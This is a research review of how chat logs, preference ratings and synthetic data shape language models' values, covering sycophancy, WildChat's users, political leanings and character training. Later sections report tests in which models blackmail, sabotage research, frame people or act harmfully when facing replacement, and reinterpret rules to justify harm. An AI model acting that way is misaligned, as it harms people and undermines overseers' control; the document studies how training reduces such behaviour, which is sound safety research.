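Users are the most plausible source of the preference for sycophantic replies in Chatbot Arena. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that preference data is more sycophantic when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the replies, because that person may believe the mistaken claim in the prompt. Arena's voters rate replies to their own prompts, and the large gap on invalid moral claims fits the conjecture. GPT-4o's thumbs ratings also came from the people who wrote the prompts. But HH-RLHF, which used paid crowdworkers, shows an equally strong overall preference for agreeable replies, so personal investment in a claim can't fully explain the preference.

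The instructions could explain the rest. HH-RLHF asks raters to put themselves in the user's place, while Community Alignment frames the task around values, and its annotators barely favour agreement. But the two datasets also differ in their annotators, prompts and candidate replies, and nobody has varied the instructions alone. If instructions or working conditions do bias ratings, the usual quality checks may miss it. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) points out that shared conditions can push many raters in the same direction, which makes their agreement with one another look like reliability. Researchers could test the effect of instructions directly by showing the same replies to the people who wrote the prompts and to independent raters, under both sets of instructions, and then training a model on each resulting set of choices.

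The evidence on judges is the cleanest because only the rubric changed, but the effect was small even with values chosen to produce one. The model trained with the neutral judge agreed inappropriately in 38 percent of cases, and no rubric changed that figure much in 1,000 steps. Most of that agreement must therefore have sources other than the rubric's emphasis, probably including the model's earlier training.

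Giving a model personal information after training had a larger effect than the rubrics. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues placed a matching profile of the user directly before the message, inappropriate agreement rose by an average of 7 points across 14 models, and by more than 21 points in GPT-4o Mini. A profile of someone else made little difference. RLHI trains a model to tailor its replies to this kind of profile, and Jin and colleagues' tests reward that tailoring but don't check whether the user is right.

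## Whose views and needs the data represents

WildChat's users are more active than most chatbot users and far more interested in creative writing, and a small number of them produced a large part of the data. Synthetic instruction sets have no users, so their requests reflect a few seed tasks and the tendencies of one model. Both skews mainly affect which questions a student model is trained on, while the opinions it learns still come largely from the teacher model. Current models offer a much narrower range of values than people choose when they have the option.

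### WildChat's users

Zhao and colleagues located WildChat's users by IP address. About 22 percent were in the United States, 16 percent in Russia, 10 percent in China and 5 percent in Hong Kong, followed by Britain, Germany and France with 3 to 4 percent each. Roughly three in ten connected from Russia, China or Hong Kong, where OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT. They could use OpenAI's models through a free site that required no account.

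The mix of languages is also unusual for a chat log. These are the shares of turns in each language:

| Dataset | English | Chinese | Russian | Spanish | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShareGPT | 92.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.3% | 7.1% |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | 78.0% | 2.5% | 2.8% | 2.4% | 14.4% |
| OpenAssistant | 56.0% | 4.1% | 10.3% | 17.6% | 12.1% |
| WildChat | 52.9% | 13.4% | 11.6% | 2.7% | 19.4% |

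Much of this variety disappears when researchers keep only the English conversations. Bhatia and colleagues did this, so the models they trained on WildChat were not trained on its Russian and Chinese messages.

WildChat does not record age, gender, education, religion or politics, so nobody can check whether its questions about abortion came mostly from men, or mostly from people on one side of the debate. Even the number of users is uncertain, because a person who chats from several places appears as several IP addresses, while an office that shares a connection may appear as one.

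The site likely drew many of its users from Hugging Face, which mainly serves people who work with machine learning, and from several Reddit forums where users shared the link. Zhao and colleagues suspect that anonymity also attracted people who wanted conversations they would avoid on a site with accounts. Sexual content makes up 89 percent of the user turns that OpenAI's moderation tool flagged, which fits that suspicion.

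### Heavy users and automated traffic

*AI Fiction in the Wild* (Gupta, Antoniak and Walsh, 2026) used a language model to find requests for fiction in WildChat's 573,000 English conversations. The researchers counted stories, roleplay, fan fiction and erotica as fiction, and checked the model's labels against their own reading of 300 conversations. Fiction made up 34 percent of conversations, but 2 percent of the users who requested it accounted for more than 80 percent of those conversations. When the researchers counted only one conversation per user, fiction's share fell to 7.1 percent.

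One of these users kept returning to a story about Meredith Lexington, a news editor who travels back to 1994 to prevent her parents' forced marriage. WildChat has more than 30 similar conversations from this person, each with small changes to the plot. A student model trained on the dataset gets all of them as separate examples.

An invented calculation shows how quickly this adds up. If user u has n_u conversations and a fraction f_u of them are fiction, the share of fiction in the dataset is:

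$$F = \frac{\sum_u n_u f_u}{\sum_u n_u}$$

Suppose a log has 1,000 users. Of these, 980 have two conversations each, 5 percent of them fiction. The other 20 have 400 conversations each, 90 percent of them fiction. The log then contains 1,960 conversations from ordinary users and 8,000 from heavy users. A developer could use all of them or limit how many each user contributes:

| Conversations used | From the 20 heavy users | Fiction |
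|---|---|---|
| All | 80% | 73% |
| At most ten per user | 9% | 13% |
| One per user | 2% | 7% |

The effect on training can be even larger because the loss is summed over reply tokens. If stories average 600 tokens and other replies average 200, fiction makes up 89 percent of the text that the student learns to imitate from the full log.

To see how WildChat's users compare with those of a mainstream product, Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) analysed the logs of about 12,000 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot from April to September 2024. They grouped users by the number of days on which they chatted, with 1 to 10 days counting as low activity and 26 or more as high. They did the same for a later, larger release of WildChat. These are the shares of conversations on five subjects:

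| Subject | Copilot, low activity | Copilot, high activity | WildChat, low activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 5.1% | 8.9% | 14.5% |
| Creative writing | 3.5% | 6.4% | 21.6% |
| Entertainment | 4.8% | 4.1% | 2.8% |
| Travel | 3.2% | 1.2% | 0.6% |
| Shopping | 1.7% | 0.9% | 0.6% |

Even WildChat's occasional users wrote more code and fiction than Copilot's most active ones. Overall, WildChat's mix of subjects and purposes was closest to that of high-activity Copilot users. Hicke and Tomlinson also found that individuals' habits changed little over time, so WildChat's users were probably unusual from the start rather than ordinary people who had learned to do more with a chatbot.

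However, Copilot came with a search engine, and around half or more of its conversations were simple factual lookups. Some of the gap therefore reflects the difference between a search assistant and a plain chatbot.

Some of WildChat's users were probably programs. Hicke and Tomlinson found many prompts that were identical except for one piece of text, for tasks such as translation or picking out names. This traffic became so heavy that they excluded all conversations from September 2024 onwards. The original release ends in May 2024, before this traffic was at its heaviest.

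They also removed addresses that had more than 161 conversations or that appeared in more than three countries, states or languages. This filter removed 3,099 addresses (about 0.2 percent) and 677,000 conversations (about a fifth). Some of these addresses were probably shared networks rather than heavy users or programs, but hashed addresses don't reveal which.

### Who uses ChatGPT now

More than a billion people now use ChatGPT, according to OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026), and people over 35 send a growing share of the messages in almost every country. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that over half of active users mainly write in a language other than English, most often Spanish, Portuguese or Arabic. Spanish makes up less than 3 percent of WildChat's turns. OpenAI also estimates from first names that women now account for most ChatGPT usage.

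Requests to ChatGPT also differ from those in WildChat. Rijo (2026), in *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024*, reports from OpenAI's figures that practical advice is now the largest category, at 28.1 percent of requests, and that coding help is down to 4.6 percent. In WildChat, 62 percent of opening English prompts concerned writing. The age of WildChat's data can't alone explain this gap, because writing was already down to 34 percent of ChatGPT requests in July 2024, two months after the data in WildChat's first release ends. The comparison is rough, since the two classifiers use different categories and one counts messages while the other counts conversations.

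The work-related share of ChatGPT requests has fallen from 51.6 to 32.2 percent, according to Rijo's *ChatGPT work requests fall to 32.2% as writing loses its top spot* (2026). But OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) covers only personal plans, not company accounts or the coding tool Codex, so it probably understates business and technical use.

OpenAI's broad categories also hide what people in different countries want. In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) collected the complete ChatGPT histories of 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, 202,590 conversations in all, from December 2022 to February 2026. They sorted each country's conversations by OpenAI's categories, then used an algorithm to group them by meaning without fixed categories.

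The second method revealed needs that the first had merged. Translation between Urdu and English was the largest group in Pakistan, with 7.2 percent of conversations. Health was the largest in India and Brazil, and current affairs was the second largest in Nigeria. Religion was a distinct theme only in Nigeria and Pakistan, while self-reflection stood out in Brazil.

Many of these conversations call for a judgement about values. One user in India described a long-distance relationship at length, then asked whether the couple's age difference was acceptable there. A good reply requires knowledge of Indian families and a view of how much a family's approval should matter. The share of conversations in which people mainly shared feelings or reflections also rose by 13.7 percentage points between users' first three active months and their last three.

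Roy Chowdhury and Garimella's sample is itself skewed. They recruited through Clickworker, a site for paid online tasks, and included only people willing to share their history for money. Two thirds were men, ranging from 45 percent in Brazil to 77 percent in India. The median age was 24 in Pakistan and 32 in Brazil, so some apparent national differences may be differences in age or gender. Questions about earning money online were among the top five groups in India and Pakistan, as might be expected from people who do paid online tasks.

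Part of the skew may reflect who uses ChatGPT. OpenAI's *How India uses ChatGPT* reports that people aged 18 to 24 send the largest share of messages in India, and that a gender gap remains. So although the Clickworker sample represents Indians in general poorly, it may be closer to Indian ChatGPT users.

### Who enters a company's private logs

A company that trains on its own chat logs avoids the skew toward Hugging Face users, but its privacy settings also affect whose conversations are included. Under the terms in force by late 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic could train on conversations from personal accounts unless the user opted out. Both excluded business accounts by default.

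Under these terms, private logs include people who never change their settings but leave out those who care most about privacy. They also miss much professional work, because they exclude employees' company accounts. WildChat is more selective, because its double consent form limits it to people willing to have their chats published. Private logs are therefore probably broader than WildChat, but outsiders can't measure by how much without knowing who opts out.

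### The narrow range of synthetic data

Synthetic data isn't skewed by heavy users, but its requests can be even less varied. Alpaca is entirely in English, and its instructions were all generated from the same 175 seed tasks. Zhao and colleagues compared WildChat with Alpaca by converting 10,000 opening prompts from each to vectors and plotting them on a map. WildChat covered almost all of Alpaca's area, as well as areas Alpaca didn't reach. Such maps distort distances, so this is only rough evidence.

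The teacher then narrows the range of answers. If a user writes "I'm struggling with a loss", one person would prefer a reply that draws on their faith, and another a secular one. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) tested how well models cover such differences, using two dimensions from the World Values Survey. The first runs from traditional and religious values to secular and rational ones, and the second from "survival" values, which emphasise economic and physical security, to self-expression.

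The researchers took 60 everyday prompts and prepared three replies to each, one at each end of a value dimension and one in between. They asked 15,000 people, in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, to choose among these replies and a standard one from Llama. A choice at the secular or self-expression end scored 1, a balanced choice 0.5, and a choice at the other end 0. Finally, they had 21 language models answer the same prompts freely and used GPT-4o to judge where the answers fell.

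In every country, people's average scores were spread across all four combinations of traditional or secular values with survival or self-expression values. In English, replies from all 21 models leaned towards secular and self-expression values. When a model wrote four replies to a prompt, at least one favoured traditional values in only 15 percent of cases, and survival values in 30 percent. Raising the temperature, the setting that makes word choice more random, did not reliably broaden the range of values in the replies.

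Zhang and colleagues conclude that the models' answers match only 41 percent of people's preferences. This figure depends on their cutoff, which counts people as represented if they scored at least as high as the lowest-scoring model on both dimensions, and excludes anyone just below it. People also chose from replies written to differ, while the models were not asked to vary their answers. The evidence that models default to one region of values is strong, but the exact share of people left out is less certain.

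Synthetic data is risky when a teacher model with these defaults writes every reply. The student model then trains on thousands of examples with the same outlook, and nothing in them indicates that another reply would also have been reasonable.

### Do personas help?

Models can express other values when asked. Zhang and colleagues told one model to write four replies "that represent diverse values". This raised the share of four-reply sets with a reply expressing traditional values from 15 to 60 percent, and the share with one expressing survival values from 30 to 53 percent. One model with this instruction gave more useful variety than 21 models sampled separately.

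Personas are a more specific kind of instruction. In Olmo 3's data, they determine only who makes the request, and the teacher model answers in its usual way. A developer could instead tell the teacher to answer as the persona, which might also change the opinions in its answers.

When a model writes synthetic instructions as if it were a member of a particular group, the results depend on what it has learned about that group. In *Marked Personas*, Cheng, Durmus and Jurafsky (2023) asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to describe people of different races and genders. The models' descriptions contained more racial stereotypes than descriptions people wrote from the same prompts. Asking a model to write as a Nigerian user might therefore produce questions that reflect stereotypes of Nigerians and vary less than the questions real Nigerians ask.

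Real chat logs can help check whether synthetic personas make realistic requests. If personas from Nigeria rarely asked about current affairs, or personas from Pakistan rarely asked for translations, their requests would differ from those that Roy Chowdhury and Garimella collected. Even if the subjects matched, the personas' opinions might still be unrealistic.

### More users do not bring more opinions

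If a developer adds 10,000 conversations from Pakistan to a chat log, the student model will be trained on more translation requests and more questions about religion, but the same teacher model will have written the answers. If the teacher tends to give secular advice, the added data will contain more examples of secular advice to religious people. The student's answers may then conflict with these users' views more consistently, even though it has had more training on their questions.

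In the earlier formula for how prompts and teacher combine, the added users mainly change the weights w_k. They can also slightly change the teacher's probabilities, because users can influence the teacher's answers in two ways.

The language of a conversation can also affect the values a model expresses. Zhang and colleagues found that the models leaned less towards secular and self-expression values in French, Italian and Portuguese than in English. In Hindi, some models shifted towards traditional and survival values. A log with many Hindi conversations might therefore contain different opinions in its answers, as well as different questions, even if the same teacher model wrote every answer.

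Users' opinions can also reach the student model through sycophancy, when the teacher's replies echo them. The politics of a log's users would then matter even though SFT masks their messages. WildChat doesn't record its users' politics, so researchers would have to look for opinions stated in the prompts and test whether the replies follow them.

### The political leaning of training data

The most extensive study of political content in training data covers pretraining as well as the later stages. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, sampled English documents from the data behind three open model families, leaving out collections of code and mathematics. Two language models classified each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral, where neutral included everything without a clear leaning:

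| Data | Use | Left | Right | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 | Olmo 3, pretraining | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 |
| Dolmino 3 | Olmo 3, late pretraining | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 |
| RefinedWeb | Falcon 2, pretraining | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 |
| The Pile | Pythia, pretraining | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 |
| Dolci Instruct SFT | Olmo 3, SFT | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.28 |
| Dolci Instruct DPO | Olmo 3, DPO | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.46 |

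Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in every dataset, and the ratio was highest in the SFT data. The true ratios may be higher, because the classifier was more likely to miss left-leaning documents than right-leaning ones. But over 97 percent of the SFT documents had no clear leaning. Olmo's SFT set mixes chat logs and synthetic data, so it is unclear which of them accounts for the high ratio.

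Ceron and colleagues next compared the data with the models' own stances on eight policy issues, including migration, welfare and the environment. For the data, they counted the documents that supported (S) or opposed (O) each policy:

$$\text{stance} = \frac{S - O}{S + O}$$

The models responded to 239 statements from voting advice websites in seven European countries. Each statement came in six wordings with 12 different instructions, and each model answered every combination 30 times. A score near 1 or −1 means the model consistently took one side, and a score near 0 means its answers were inconsistent.

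The correlation between the stances of a dataset and those of the model trained on it averaged 0.88. It was 0.92 between the base version of Olmo 3 and its pretraining data, Dolma 3, and 0.96 between the SFT version and its SFT data. For Pythia it was 0.66 and not statistically significant, partly because the model gave many invalid answers.

Each correlation uses only eight points, one per policy, and can't show that the data caused the stances. The four pretraining datasets correlate with one another at 0.96 on average, so a model would probably match a dataset it wasn't trained on almost as well as its own. It is also hard to separate the effects of the training stages. Olmo's stances already leaned the same way before SFT, so the correlation with the SFT data may largely reflect what the model had learned in pretraining.

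A correlation also ignores the strength of the stances. If a dataset scores 0.2, 0.1 and −0.1 on three policies and a model scores 0.8, 0.4 and −0.4, the correlation is 1, although the model's stances are four times as strong. To learn whether the data affects the model's stances, researchers would have to change the data's political content, train again from the same starting model and compare the results. Bhatia and colleagues came closer to this, since they started each pair of models from the same base.

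Their findings are compatible with those of Ceron and colleagues, because a model can decline to take sides on abortion in open conversation, as the WildChat students did, and still lean left when it has to agree or disagree on a questionnaire. The ratio of left to right is also weak evidence of how often a model gives an opinion at all.

### Data collected to cover more people

PRISM, the source of Bhatia and colleagues' test questions, was an attempt to record whose preferences a dataset contains. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries through Prolific, a site for paid research participants. They matched the British and American samples to the census by age, gender and ethnicity, and ran 33 further national studies with quotas for each region of the world.

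Participants first described themselves and their values in a survey. They then held about six conversations each: two on any subject, two about something important to them, and two on something controversial where they lived. Up to four of 21 models answered each opening message, and the participant rated every reply from "Terrible" to "Perfect". Each rating links to a participant's profile, so researchers can study who preferred what, which they can't do with WildChat.

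PRISM is still skewed towards White, Western and educated people, and everyone in it speaks English. Community Alignment, which Zhang and colleagues built, covers fewer countries but more languages. HH-RLHF, the older preference set, shows how small the group behind such data can be:

| | HH-RLHF | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 169,352 | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| People | 115 | 1,500 | 3,603 |
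| Comparisons not in English | 0% | 1% | 66% |
| Balanced by age, gender and ethnicity | No | 473 people in two countries | 2,215 people in five countries |

HH-RLHF averages nearly 1,500 comparisons per person, so a few annotators' tastes can strongly influence the data. In Community Alignment, the median is 67 comparisons per person. Annotators there saw four replies at a time, and a model wrote three of them together, with instructions to make them differ. At least ten people judged the replies to each of 2,582 prompts, which shows where they disagree.

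Recruiting more people does not help if the replies they choose from are all alike. Zhang and colleagues tested this using PRISM's prompts with three sets of candidate replies: PRISM's originals from 21 models, separate samples from one Llama model, and replies that the same Llama model wrote to differ from each other. GPT-4o picked the reply that best expressed each of four values, such as traditional or secular. The researchers then used these picks to train two Llama models towards each value with SFT, DPO and GRPO.

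GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answers to the untrained model's about 70 to 90 percent of the time when training used the deliberately varied replies, but only about as often as chance when it used PRISM's original replies or the separate samples. This is consistent with the value-gap explanation for why UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF changed stances so little.

The experiment does not measure the effect of consulting a broader group of people, because GPT-4o made the choices in place of PRISM's participants. GPT-4o also judged the results, so its criteria for a traditional answer shaped both the training and the test. A direct test would have HH-RLHF's annotators and a balanced group choose among the same varied replies to the same prompts, train one model on each group's choices, and then ask people from each country which model serves them better.

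## Predicting, filtering and designing the data

Before training on a chat log or synthetic dataset, developers can estimate what it will teach, keep only the replies that show a trait they want, or have a model write new replies that follow stated principles. The estimates have been fairly accurate in some cases, largely because they detect whether a model will start to refuse more or less often. Training on replies written from stated principles can greatly reduce harmful behaviour in safety tests, especially when the replies explain the reasons for a decision. Its effect on political stances is mostly unknown.

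### Predicting value changes before training

Olmo 3's values moved in different directions during SFT and DPO. Sun and colleagues tested whether they could have predicted such changes from the training data alone. They estimated the direction in which a dataset would push the model's activations, then compared it with a separate direction for each value.

For a DPO pair, they subtracted the activations for the rejected reply from those for the preferred one:

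$$d_i = h(x_i, y_{w,i}) - h(x_i, y_{l,i})$$

For SFT, they subtracted the activations for the reply the model would have written itself from those for the example reply. The direction u_v for a value v came from example replies in their values test, which range from strongly opposing a value to strongly favouring it. The score for each value is the dot product of its direction with the dataset's average difference:

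$$\hat s_v = \Big(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} d_i\Big)\cdot u_v$$

As an invented example, suppose activations consisted of two numbers instead of thousands, and the average difference was (0.6, −0.2):

| Value | Direction | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Luxury | (0.8, 0.6) | 0.36 |
| Humour | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.20 |
| Trauma responsiveness | (−0.6, 0.8) | −0.52 |

Luxury is predicted to gain the most and trauma responsiveness to lose the most. Only the order of the scores matters. Humour's positive score, for example, does not mean that the model will express more humour, because almost any dataset might point somewhat in that direction.

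For DPO on Olmo 3, the predicted order and the actual order of the changes had a Spearman correlation of 0.741, where 1 means identical orders and 0 means no relation. Using 1 percent of a dataset gave similar results, so the prediction takes little compute.

The method could have achieved much of its high correlation by detecting only a drop in refusals, because that drop was the main reason Olmo's values changed during DPO. Sun and colleagues rewrote the test to avoid refusals, but many values still rose and fell together. Using only the few main directions that the values share sometimes predicted the changes slightly better than using each value's full direction. The method sometimes beat a ranking based on refusals alone, so it may detect more than the drop in refusals.

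In *where do llm values come from*, the longer post on this work, Sun and colleagues describe their results as somewhat inconclusive. Most predictions for other models and datasets were better than chance, but the predictions failed for two of Olmo's SFT stages and for DPO on the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF. In the HH-RLHF data, the preferred replies were safer than the rejected ones, so the method predicted a safer model. But even the preferred replies were much less safe than what Olmo would have written, and Olmo became less safe. The value gap has the same weakness, because it also compares the two replies with each other rather than with the model's own.

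A dataset's effect depends on the model's existing habits in another way. When Sun and colleagues swapped the preferred and rejected replies in 16,000 of Olmo's DPO pairs, the model's values changed more, and more predictably, than with the original pairs. The swapped pairs rewarded caution that SFT had already taught, while the original pairs discouraged it.

Sun and colleagues also tried replacing activations with text embeddings, which represent a text's meaning without using the model being trained. Embeddings worked better for SFT, and activations worked better for DPO. But embeddings failed on a set of buggy programming examples that lowered some of Olmo's safety-related values. The requests looked harmless as text, but activations predicted the effect with moderate accuracy. A developer who only reads the data, or has another model read it, could miss such an effect.

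### Filtering WildChat

Further SFT on WildChat made Olmo's SFT model safer. When Sun and colleagues trained the same SFT model on only the half of WildChat that pushed towards safer values, it became safer than the one trained on all of WildChat, even with half as many examples. By contrast, DPO on only the less safe half of HH-RLHF's helpfulness data made the model less safe than DPO on all of it.

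When the researchers kept the half that opposed the overall change, the model's values changed less, and the changes were harder to predict. Filtering could therefore strengthen an effect the dataset already had, but this result is only weak evidence that it can reverse one. The safer half of WildChat may also contain more refusals, in which case the filter would be selecting mainly for caution.

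A stricter filter removes every example that involves values. *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (2026) describes using one to give base models a neutral starting point for DPO. The researchers sampled 50,000 examples from Tülu 3's SFT data and had a Qwen model check each one against 66 values from a constitution, a document that sets out how an AI model should behave. They discarded every example relevant to at least one value, then drew 19,748 from the rest, keeping the mix of sources close to the original.

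Such a filter removes examples that teach those values directly, but the student may still be far from neutral. Google DeepMind's experiments with Gemini replies showed that a student can infer a teacher's behaviour from its other replies, even when that behaviour is missing from the training data. A base model also has values from pretraining, which this filter does not remove.

### Selecting the best of several replies

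Filtering can leave gaps in the topics a dataset covers. Active inheritance avoids this by keeping every prompt and choosing among several replies to each. Shimabucoro and colleagues proposed it in 2024, alongside their tests of passive inheritance.

For each prompt x, one or more models write a set of k candidate replies, Y(x). A scoring function f measures the chosen trait, and the developer keeps the reply with the highest score:

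$$\hat y(x) = \arg\max_{y' \in Y(x)} f(x, y')$$

For an unwanted trait such as toxicity, the developer keeps the reply with the lowest score. The developer then trains the student on the chosen replies with ordinary SFT, so the scoring function can be any program that outputs a number.

Shimabucoro and colleagues tested this on text openings that tend to draw toxic continuations. They selected the least toxic reply either from ten samples by one model or from samples by five models. As a control, they trained other students on replies chosen at random from the same candidates. The table gives a worst-case toxicity score, where lower is better:

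| Student | Source of replies | Before training | Random choice | Least toxic choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | One model | 71.7 | 68.1 | 50.7 |
| Mixtral | One model | 65.2 | 70.3 | 43.2 |
| Llama 2 7B | Five models | 71.7 | 70.5 | 42.7 |
| Mixtral | Five models | 65.2 | 72.6 | 42.5 |

Random choice hardly helped Llama and made Mixtral worse, so the improvement came from the selection. However, the training and test prompts came from the same collection, which makes this an easy test of generalisation. The score can also mislead. In one published example, the trained model answered a political rant by saying that it could not produce profanity or insults, which is not toxic but doesn't continue the text.

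The random control matters for other traits too. When the researchers selected the longest of the five models' replies, Llama's average length rose from 196 to 326 tokens. It rose to 344 with randomly selected replies, so selecting for length added nothing.

Selection also needs candidates that show the trait. If a share p of the teacher's replies have it, and each sample is independent, the chance that at least one of k samples has it is:

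$$1-(1-p)^k$$

With ten samples, the chance that at least one shows a given trait is 89 percent if the trait appears in a fifth of replies, but only 18 percent if it appears in 2 percent. The narrow range of values that Zhang and colleagues found in current models is therefore a serious obstacle, because a developer selecting for traditional values would often find no reply that expresses them.

### Writing replies to fit a character

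A developer can describe the character a model should have and ask a teacher to write in that character, instead of waiting for a suitable reply. Companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI train models to match written descriptions of this kind but don't publish all the details. In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) released the first open version of this kind of training. They trained three small models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families to take on 11 characters, including humorous, loving, sycophantic and malicious ones.

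The researchers wrote a constitution of about ten first-person statements for each character. They collected general prompts and prompts related to each statement. The teacher, GLM 4.5 Air, answered the prompts with the constitution in its system prompt, and its answers became the preferred replies for DPO. The student answered the same prompts without the constitution, and its answers became the rejected replies. Unlike the pairs in UltraFeedback, these pairs differ consistently in the traits the developer wants to teach.

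In the last stage, the student wrote its own training data. It produced 10,000 reflections on its character, such as a long encyclopedia-style biography of itself, and 2,000 conversations in which it played both sides. The researchers fine-tuned it on these texts to teach it details that the constitution had left out.

To test whether the character lasted, the researchers had the original model answer a question, then had the trained model reply to the follow-up message "Tell me more". A classifier tried to identify the character from that reply. Its F1 score, where 1 is perfect, was between 0.66 and 0.84 after DPO and between 0.86 and 0.95 after the last stage. When users told the models to stop role-playing, the trained models also kept their characters more reliably than models that only had a system prompt.

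Training with the loving constitution made the three models more alike, raising the average correlation between their rankings of about 150 traits from 0.44 to 0.87. Alpaca's effect on stances had depended heavily on the base model, but this result suggests that data written for a purpose can partly override differences between base models.

Maiya and colleagues report almost no loss of general ability except with the malicious character, but Qwen's scores also fell on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. Its score dropped from 54.7 to 47.4 with the loving character and to 47.9 with a character meant to tell hard truths and put human flourishing first. Both drops are much larger than the standard errors of about 1 point. GLM 4.5 Air served as the teacher and also judged several of the tests, so its judgments could favour its own version of each character.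 The researchers acknowledge this risk of circularity and recommend human raters.

### Explaining the reasons

Anthropic has published more evidence about what the replies themselves should contain. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, used tests in which an AI agent has a chance to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 took such actions in 22 percent of cases. They fine-tuned it on several synthetic datasets:

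| Training data | Amount | Harmful actions |
|---|---|---|
| No additional training | None | 22% |
| Similar temptations, with replies that resist them | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| The same, with replies that also reason about ethics | About 30 million tokens | 3% |
| More of the same | 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face an ethical dilemma | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

All the replies to the temptation scenarios showed the right behaviour, but that alone had little effect. To get replies with more ethical reasoning, the researchers added an instruction to the system prompt, such as to be open about uncertainty and opposed to deception, then removed the instruction before training.

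In the advice data, the user faced the dilemma and the model only advised them. This was less like the test, but it worked with far fewer tokens. The model trained on it also did best on a broader automated check of behaviour. By contrast, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on the temptation scenarios, almost never blackmailed in the test but behaved badly in unfamiliar situations more often than later models.

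To make the advice data, the researchers divided Anthropic's constitution into sections and generated situations related to each. Claude drafted the user's message and revised it, then answered it under a system prompt that encouraged replies in line with the constitution. It reread the exchange alongside the relevant section and rewrote the answer.

Without the rewrite, the student still took harmful actions in 19 percent of cases, hardly better than before training. Leaving out the revision of the user's message raised the rate only to 2 percent, an increase within the margin of error. This is strong evidence for putting effort into replies. It is less clear why the advice data needed a full rewrite when a system prompt had been enough for the temptation scenarios.

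### Teaching principles before conversations

Developers can also train a model on ordinary text about a constitution. Kutasov and colleagues trained a base model on synthetic documents about the constitution and on stories about AI systems that behave well, then fine-tuned it on general conversations. The rate of blackmail fell from 65 to 19 percent, although the stories were not about blackmail. In a related experiment, the benefits of the constitution documents lasted through reinforcement learning for harmlessness.

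Such documents can change what a model learns from the same conversations. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a Llama base model on documents that gave different explanations for the same preferences about cheese. One set attributed the preferences to a belief in affordable goods, and the other to a liking for American culture. They then fine-tuned both copies identically on replies that expressed these preferences, such as favoring cream cheese over Brie. The first copy came to prefer cheaper options in art and transport, and the second took more pro-American political positions.

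The cheese experiment is a toy case, but it shows why a dataset's replies don't fully determine the values a student learns, so prediction methods also need to account for the student. Sun and colleagues' use of activations does this in principle, but they did not test it on a case like this.

Li and colleagues also tried the method on scenarios in which an agent learns that its company may replace it. Training on documents about the principles and then on example conversations reduced the rate of harmful actions from 68 to 5 percent in Qwen2.5-32B and from 54 to 7 percent in Qwen3-32B. Training on conversations with written-out reasoning, without the documents, reduced the rates only to 48 and 14 percent. But with much more of this conversation data, Qwen3 did nearly as well without the documents as with them.

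The content of the principles also mattered. Some models that had learned only a list of rules reinterpreted them to justify harmful actions. Qwen2.5 did this in 20 percent of cases, compared with 12 percent when the researchers added more detailed rules and 2 percent when they explained the reasons for the original rules.

### Starting at the beginning of pretraining

If a model forms its characters during pretraining, the desired character may be easier to teach at that stage. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) gives some support for this. Directions for character traits taken from a base model could still steer its fully trained versions, though the study covers only four traits in two model families.

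Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) built on this idea in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*. They chose about a tenth of the documents in a pretraining set, half harmful and half harmless by volume. A Qwen model read each document up to a random point and wrote a comment there, averaging 53 tokens. In the comment, the assistant reflects on the text in the first person and cites articles of a constitution. The same special marker comes before each comment and, later, before the assistant's replies in chat.

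The researchers trained three models with 3 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens. The pretraining data included comments throughout for one model, only near the end for another, and not at all for the third. All three had the same supervised fine-tuning. The researchers tested them on moral dilemmas that the training had not targeted. The model with comments throughout favoured the risky choice 18 percentage points less often than the model with none, and 19 points less often than the one with late comments. It ranked truthfulness and justice highest, while the other two ranked learning and creativity highest.

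In smaller models with less pretraining, these advantages were only about 2 and 4 points. Whether they keep growing in much larger models is unknown. Late comments worked at least as well as early ones for resistance to jailbreaks. The researchers measured the probability of each option because the models often hedged or refused when they could answer freely. The results show which option a model leans towards, but users might see something different in conversation.

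### Side effects of chosen values

Training a model in one value can change others. In *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour*, Arora, Schluter and colleagues (2026) tested this with 15 values, including empathy, honesty, creativity and deception. They used a Mistral model to label the values expressed in four preference datasets, including UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF. For each value, they kept the pairs in which only one reply expressed it and marked that reply as preferred. They then used DPO to train eight versions of Llama, OLMo 2 and Mistral on each value's pairs.

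Training a model to express one value also made it express related ones. Models trained for justice often expressed fairness, and those trained for creativity expressed innovation. Training for any of the values increased language that showed empathy or validated the user. Models refused harmful requests more often after training for empathy, honesty or legality. They refused less often after training for creativity, and the drop was larger than for violence or deception. The creativity set had 30,779 pairs and the violence set had 637, so the amount of training may explain part of the difference between those two.

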